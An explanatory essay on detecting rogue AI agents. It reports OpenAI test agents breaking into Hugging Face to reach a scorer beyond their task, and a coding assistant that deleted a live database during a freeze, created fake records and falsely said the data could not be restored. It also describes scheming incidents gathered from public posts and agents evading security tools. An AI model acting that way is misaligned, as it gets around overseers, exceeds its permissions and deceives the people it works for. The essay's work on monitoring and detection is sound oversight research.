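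The researchers recognised the successful forgeries only on their third visit, after OpenAI had given them a much larger set of transcripts. The first set, about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. An investigator with a partial record should therefore ask who selected it and how.

### The objection that the inquiry was not independent

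Readers on the discussion site LessWrong criticised these arrangements in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". OpenAI could remove any non-public information other than the general terms of the engagement, and it could decline to invite the same researchers next time. It had also supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. Another reader objected to using a model that had taken part in the attack, because the method would fail if such models ever covered for one another. A third pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first data proved inadequate.

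Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing they considered important beyond what the report notes.

The critics are right that the terms gave OpenAI a lot of influence. That influence probably limited the questions researchers asked more than it distorted their answer about the agents' motives. OpenAI had little to gain from a finding that its agents were after the scorer rather than the solutions, and the report includes plenty that embarrasses the company, such as evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had more reason to avoid asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It also asked the researchers to examine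 whether the test itself had contributed. They found that it had, because impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat, which is probably true but also convenient for OpenAI.

### Transcripts that users share in public

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which needs no company's permission because it collects transcripts that users have posted online. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs describe its method in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They gathered 3,391,950 posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

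A cheap AI model discarded all but 183,420 of the posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the remaining posts out of 9 for evidence of scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. About one in 200, or 895 posts, scored 5 or more. After merging reports of the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify, and none scored 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, but allows for partial evidence, a minor incident or some doubt about the source.

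The only score of 8 went to MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the attack as outside what the person who deployed the agent intended. They base this on instructions that the anonymous operator supplied.

The 698 incidents include behaviour that is only misaligned or only covert, so they don't all show hidden goals. Even a fairly clear case can be ambiguous. If a coding agent reports that it has tested a program when it hasn't, it may be deceiving its user or it may have lost track of what it did, the same ambiguity as with the losing chess player. The Observatory tells its AI model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. This rule is sensible, but it is also a normative assumption, and with a less cautious rule the Observatory would count more scheming in the same posts.

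Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scoring on 52 posts. Agreement between two human experts was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus was 0.77. So readers tend to interpret the same post in similar ways, but they could all be wrong about the agent because they see only what the user chose to post.

The context a user leaves out of a post may matter more than what the post contains. A link to a shared chat normally preserves a long stretch of the conversation, and the researchers consider such links impossible to fake. But agents do much of their work outside chat pages, and users usually share that work as screenshots, which anyone can crop or edit. A screenshot of an agent deleting files may omit the message in which the user told it to clear some space.

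Trends in the Observatory's counts are also hard to interpret. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. This suggests that increased discussion doesn't fully explain the rise, but people may also have been giving agents more work. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice June's figure. Since the Observatory had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March, July may have been less of a jump than the title suggests.

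Bollinger and colleagues rank publicly shared transcripts among their three most promising ways to detect a loss of control. They are probably right that such transcripts make it possible to spot new kinds of bad behaviour with little effort. But the method depends on a user who notices the behaviour and posts it, so it works poorly for agents that nobody is watching. If the price-watching agent had started lying to its suppliers after its owner died, nobody would have been there to record the lies and share them.

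### Why inside access still leaves an inference

A company investigating its own agent can infer the agent's goal much more accurately than an outsider can. It can read the agent's instructions and reasoning, look up what training rewarded, and run the same model again in a different situation. It can therefore rule out explanations that an outside log leaves open, such as the theory that the July agents only wanted the answers.

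Written reasoning is particularly useful when the agent has no reason to disguise it. The July agents expected the scorer to examine their actions but apparently not their reasoning, and a search for attempts to manipulate the reasoning found none. This makes the reasoning easier to trust than the tool results. It could still misrepresent how the model reached its decisions, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues call "unfaithful reasoning".

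What agents write can be hard to understand. Many passages were so compressed that Wijk and colleagues could only guess what parts of them meant. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and they first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

New experiments are also limited, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Even honest experiments cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. An investigator can reasonably report that most of the July agents they examined acted as if learning about the scorer would help them or the group to pass. But the transcripts don't show whether those agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that nobody was checking.

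## Combining the findings into a judgement

The checks usually leave an investigator with several partial findings. For example, the intruder's quick recovery from errors may suggest a language model, the bill may lead to a payment card, and the account holder may not have answered two letters. To judge from these whether the agent is rogue, the investigator needs to know how strong each finding is as evidence, how common rogue agents are, and whether the findings are independent.

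### What each observer can establish

The table below assumes that all four observers exist and keep their normal records. "Direct" means the observer can answer the question from its own records, and "by proxy" means it can only infer an answer from them. "Compelled records" means the observer would need somebody else's files, normally through the police or a court. "Not at all" means the observer has nothing relevant and no realistic way to get it.

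| Question | Host | Network operator | Model provider | Incident responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI agent acting without a person steering it? | By proxy | By proxy | By proxy | By proxy |
| Where does it run? | Direct | By proxy | By proxy | Compelled records |
| Who pays for it? | By proxy | Not at all | By proxy | Compelled records |
| Does anyone answer for it? | By proxy | By proxy | By proxy | Compelled records |
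| Did that owner authorise the conduct? | Compelled records | Not at all | By proxy | Compelled records |
| Does it copy itself or resist removal? | Direct | By proxy | By proxy | Direct |
| What is it trying to do? | Compelled records | Not at all | By proxy | By proxy |

Several of these cells are debatable. The model provider can see directly that a model is choosing the actions, but it can't always tell whether a person typed an instruction, so its cell for steering has the weaker mark. The host knows which card it charges, but not always whose money it is. Most network operators can't tell whether anyone answers for an agent, except a home internet provider, which can forward a letter to its subscriber.

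A transcript may contain the owner's instructions, so the model provider's cell for authorisation could arguably say "direct". But the owner may have given permission elsewhere or divided the work between several providers. The host's cell for copying says "direct" because the host can see new machines on its own platform and the key that started them, while whether the owner wanted those machines falls under authorisation.

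Only three of the 28 cells are marked "direct", and they all concern where the agent is or whether it has spread. No observer can directly establish whether anyone answers for the agent, whether its owner authorised the conduct or what it is trying to do. Most definitions of "rogue" depend on at least one of these, so an outsider can usually judge only how likely it is that an agent is rogue.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

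The standard way to update a probability is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. If one agent in five is rogue, the odds are 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an agent is rogue before the investigator learns of a finding. They come from the base rate, which is how common rogue agents are among everything examined. The posterior odds are the odds after the investigator learns of the finding. If several findings are independent, the investigator can multiply the prior odds by each finding's likelihood ratio.

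Here is an invented example. A host runs a million agents, and ten of them are rogue in the sense that nobody is directing them. The host has three checks:

- **Traffic.** This flags a server that contacts a model provider far more than the customer's business would explain. It catches 90% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.
- **Notice.** The host writes to the account holder and flags the agent if it gets no satisfactory explanation. This catches only 50% of rogue agents, because the rest answer from their owners' mailboxes. It wrongly flags 1% of the others.
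- **Copies.** This flags an agent that appears on new servers in a country the account has never used. It catches 80% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 4% of the others.

The host runs the traffic check on everyone and each later check only on the agents that are still under suspicion.

| After | Rogue agents flagged | Other agents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic check | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
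| Notice check | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Copies check | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% |

The fractions are averages over many such groups of a million. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratios are 900, 50 and 20, which multiply to 900,000. Multiplying that by the prior odds of about 1 to 100,000 gives posterior odds of about 9 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

Rogue agents are so rare that more than 99% of the traffic check's flags are wrong, even though the check looks excellent on paper. If the host acts only on agents that fail all three checks, its flags are usually right, but it misses 6.4 of the ten rogue agents. Acting on any agent that fails at least two checks would catch 8.5 of the ten, but it would also catch about 450 innocent agents and require the host to write to a million customers.

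The answer also depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. If only one agent in the million were rogue, an agent that failed all three checks would have a 47% chance of being rogue. If a hundred were, the chance would be 99%.

Nobody has measured the error rates of real checks well enough to do this calculation for an actual host. Bollinger and colleagues rate the value of 12 observable traces as low, medium or high, but these ratings can't be multiplied together, because two traces rated "high" might have likelihood ratios of 3 and 300.

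### When the checks share a cause

The multiplication works only if the checks' errors are independent. Suppose criminals run 100 of the million agents on stolen accounts. These agents aren't rogue, because the criminals are directing them. But all 100 still fail all three checks, since their traffic is unusual for the account, the real account holder can't explain it, and the criminals rent servers in new countries.

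The host would now flag 3.6 rogue agents and about 100 stolen accounts, so only about 3.5% of its flags would be right, not 90%. This could happen without any change in the checks' overall error rates. The notice check wrongly flags 1% of the million agents, or about 10,000, and the 100 stolen accounts can easily be among them, so a host that had tested each check separately would find nothing wrong.

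To tell a stolen account from an agent with no operator, the host needs evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as a login by somebody who typed a password and then set up the agent by hand. A fourth check that stolen accounts also fail would not help. Even if the host finds that the account was stolen, that doesn't prove a person is in charge, since OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials in July.

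Rogue agents can also share features, which changes how many the host catches. Separately, the three checks catch nine, five and eight of the ten rogue agents. All three checks would catch the same two to five agents, depending on how much these groups overlap.

### Why a human attacker is usually the likelier explanation

Criminals directing AI agents are now a common explanation for AI-driven intrusions. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The NCSC's advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are hacking harnesses that security teams originally used to test their own defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

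Artex is the framework getting the most attention. According to Martin, it was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, also describes numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

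Most known cases without a human attacker are tests in which a model reached real systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that this happened over the summer with models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta during security evaluations. By comparison, Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These figures suggest that human misuse is far more common, though they don't give a usable ratio because one account can launch many attacks or none.

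The new frameworks also weaken some possible signs of a rogue agent. The NCSC describes the frameworks as fast, exhaustive in their searches and quick to learn from failure, so an agent's over-thoroughness is weak evidence that no human is directing it. CISA tells defenders to look for disabled security tools, which might otherwise suggest that an agent is escaping oversight.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a rogue agent would repair the security hole it had used, to keep later intruders out. Criminals have long patched machines they have hijacked so that rival criminals can't take them over, so Bollinger and colleagues' view that the behaviour has no direct equivalent among human attackers seems wrong. The likelihood ratio for such a repair may therefore be close to 1.

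The NCSC adds that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. An investigator's flagged cases will therefore include a higher proportion of human-directed attacks than a random sample of AI agents would.

The official reports can also be wrong, because investigators can easily miss the use of AI or misjudge who is behind it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that AI assistance doesn't show in the records of many incidents. In one case, Sophos could examine the attackers' development framework only because the attackers had left it on a device. If investigators assume that a human directs every attack, their counts will appear to confirm it. Hugging Face made a reasonable guess of this kind in July, but it was wrong.

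Specific evidence can still outweigh the base rate. Suppose that human-directed intrusions outnumber escaped tests by 50 to 1, and that an escaped test agent is 100 times as likely as a criminal's agent to read only datasets about hacking tests. The odds would then be 2 to 1 that an intruder that did this was an escaped test agent. Both numbers are invented, but at a base rate of 50 to 1, a clue has to be more than 50 times as likely under the rarer explanation before an investigator should prefer it.

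### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning indicators

Some proposals count warning signs instead of estimating odds. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. They borrow from military intelligence the distinction between an indicator, which is something to watch for, and an indication, which is evidence that it has happened.

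An outsider could look for only some of the seven. According to the report, unauthorised resource acquisition may show up as odd requests to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission or attempts to copy data out. A host can see some of these. But only the developer or somebody else with internal records can see the signs of scheming, which are missing or inconsistent written reasoning, and the signs of drift, which include unrecorded changes to the model.

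Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for an emergency in which control has fundamentally failed. The level depends partly on how many indicators occur together. Two in the same system point to Level 3, and three or more in a single case are among the signs of Level 4.

The leading example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows the difficulty with counting findings. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They classify this one incident as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming.

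These three indicators all come from an agent covering up one mistake. Their definitions also overlap, since concealing an error is an example of self-preservation and can also be deception. As with the stolen accounts, three indicators with one cause are much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

The case's warning level is also unclear. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The coding assistant qualifies if any one of these is enough, but not if all are required, because the incident was isolated, and isolated incidents in real use belong to Level 2.

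The levels are meant mainly for tracking the risk from AI in general, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. A government could use the list to decide what information to collect. A host with one suspicious server would learn more from finding out how often each sign appears on servers without a rogue agent, but the framework doesn't cover this.

### Whether "rogue" should mean something outsiders can check

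Since outsiders can answer so few of the seven questions directly, one response is to define "rogue" using only what they can check. An agent might count as rogue if it enters systems without permission, spreads to machines nobody has given it, or comes back after a host removes it. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues similarly recommended that investigators focus on "what the outputs are and whether or not they are bad".

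The case for using a visible criterion is fairly strong. If the definition depends on what the owner intended, hosts must rely mainly on the owner's account, and owners can have reasons to lie whether or not they intended what the agent did. Two hosts with the same logs could reach different conclusions because one customer lied more convincingly. With a visible criterion, both hosts would reach the same conclusion, and could do so while the agent was still running.

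Critics can reply that such a definition misses some of the most worrying agents. Bollinger and colleagues describe "institutional compromise", in which an organisation legitimately deploys an agent that then goes beyond what anyone intended. They consider this the nearer danger because it requires no new capability. One interviewee expected such an agent to start by mapping the organisation's security tools, then use only approved software so that its traffic looked like an engineer's.

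A hospital's AI purchasing agent, under orders to cut costs, might cancel the maintenance contract for the ventilators, using a login the hospital gave it for managing contracts. The host would see a customer using its own software normally. Only the hospital's staff could know that nobody wanted the contract cancelled, and they might not notice until a ventilator broke down.

Harmless agents can also meet a criterion based on visible signs. The price-watching agent whose owner has died only resells headphones, but it may have an expired card, unanswered letters and a restart rule that brings its server back. A definition based on those signs would count it as rogue.

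Supporters of visible criteria could avoid this by also requiring harm. But the definition would then include an agent that sends fraudulent invoices on its owner's orders, making it a definition of harmful agents. That may be a good category for a host to use, but it would not distinguish an agent that has escaped control from one that a criminal controls.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill mixes the two approaches. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, an agent can qualify by subverting a shutdown mechanism or by pursuing goals its designers did not intend. An outsider may be able to see the first but not the second, and so could sometimes establish that an agent meets the definition but never that it doesn't.

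The critics seem right about what "rogue" means. It differs from "dangerous" because it describes an agent's relationship to the people entitled to control it, and much of that relationship is invisible from outside. But supporters of visible criteria are right that a host can't wait for the owner's records while an agent is breaking into other people's computers.

### A temporary hold before a verdict

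A host can meet both concerns by deciding separately whether to stop an agent and whether to call it rogue. Visible conduct would justify a temporary hold, but nobody would call the agent rogue until someone had examined internal records, such as its instructions and approvals.

Holding an agent and calling it rogue need different amounts of evidence. In the example of the invented host, leaving aside the stolen accounts, suppose that wrongly holding an agent for a day costs its owner $200, and leaving a rogue agent running for a day causes $20,000 of damage. Holding an agent is then worthwhile if the chance that it is rogue exceeds about 1% (200 ÷ 20,200). After the traffic check, the chance is 0.9%, which is not quite enough. After the notice check, it is 31%, so the host should hold the agent, even though calling it rogue would probably be a mistake.

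Stolen accounts are much less of a problem when the host is deciding whether to hold an agent than when it is deciding whether the agent is rogue. With the 100 criminals included, the notice check would leave 4.5 rogue agents, 100 stolen accounts and about nine innocent customers. Only about 4% of these are rogue agents, but about 92% are either rogue agents or stolen accounts, and the host has good reason to stop both.

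A hold should also preserve evidence. CISA tells organisations to decide in advance who may carry out tested containment actions, and to practise saving disk images and memory contents quickly. A host that can cut an agent off from the internet while leaving its machine running can limit the damage and still copy the agent's working notes.

In the meantime, the host can report what it has established. For example, it could write, "An AI agent using this account entered three other customers' databases. The account holder has not replied. We do not know who authorised it." This is enough to warn the victims, and it doesn't give a careless or criminal owner the excuse that the agent went rogue.

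A hold can do serious harm if the server does something important, so a host should be slower to cut off a hospital than a headphone reseller. It can also warn copies of the agent running elsewhere. A hold doesn't help with the purchasing agent, whose visible conduct never looks suspicious. The hospital would have to find that problem itself, by comparing the agent's decisions with what the hospital's managers wanted.

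The records may also never arrive. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's server, and in other cases the owner may have died. A temporary hold could then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The host can prevent this by setting a date to review the hold, but it should still be willing to record "unknown" as the final answer. Automatically treating agents with missing records as rogue would mislabel many abandoned scripts, while automatically clearing them would give owners a good reason to delete records.

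### Pooling evidence between companies

Companies could answer more of the seven questions by combining their records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they matched their findings in July. Bollinger and colleagues want infrastructure companies to share data with independent monitors under agreed rules. They also propose an international monitoring body with linked national or regional parts. It would be independent of the leading AI developers and could start with philanthropic money. Government AI safety institutes would help it access companies' closed records.

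Such a body would have a clear advantage over any one company. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may deliberately use other models. A hosting company can see a suspicious server but not what the agent running on it is asking a model to do.

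Matching the two sets of records can be simple, because the model provider logs the address each request comes from and the host knows which customer was using that address at the time. Suppose the two companies share a million customers and each flags 1,000 of them. If their flags were unrelated, about one customer would be on both lists by chance, so a match would be a good reason to investigate.

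But the companies would have to record why they flagged each customer. If the host had acted on a warning from the model provider, all 1,000 names could match without adding any evidence. A pool of shared alerts could easily make this worse, because one company's mistaken suspicion might come back to it as confirmation from five others. Stolen accounts would also appear on both lists for the same reason. But pooling could help find this error, since one company may know that a password leaked when the other doesn't.

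Companies and governments already share some kinds of evidence. CISA's alert on hacking frameworks includes a contribution from Canada's cyber agency and refers readers to work by the FBI, the NCSC, Google and Microsoft. The shared evidence is mostly about known tools and how to recognise them. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a security engineer who had found that such hand-written descriptions of known threats worked better than automatic alerts about unusual behaviour. The descriptions are also easier to share because they needn't name customers.

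Sharing customer records is much harder because it raises privacy problems and companies have little reason to volunteer evidence that might embarrass them. Another interviewee described tools that let developers share their security logs and get an analysis of anything unusual in return. The analysis gives honest participants a reason to join, but an owner with something to hide can stay out. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or copies across different companies' systems as low without regulatory access and high with it.

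A sensible first step would be to share records only for cases that have already led to a hold. This would expose far fewer customers than continuous monitoring, and investigators would know which times, addresses and credentials to ask about. It would miss cases that look harmless to each company separately, so it couldn't replace broader monitoring. But it would let companies measure how often their flags were right, which they need to know before putting real numbers into a calculation like the one above.

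Pooled company records would not cover an open-weight agent running on a home computer. Public databases already collect complaints from people who have dealt with such agents, but according to Bollinger and colleagues, no existing arrangement commits a government or company to investigate them.
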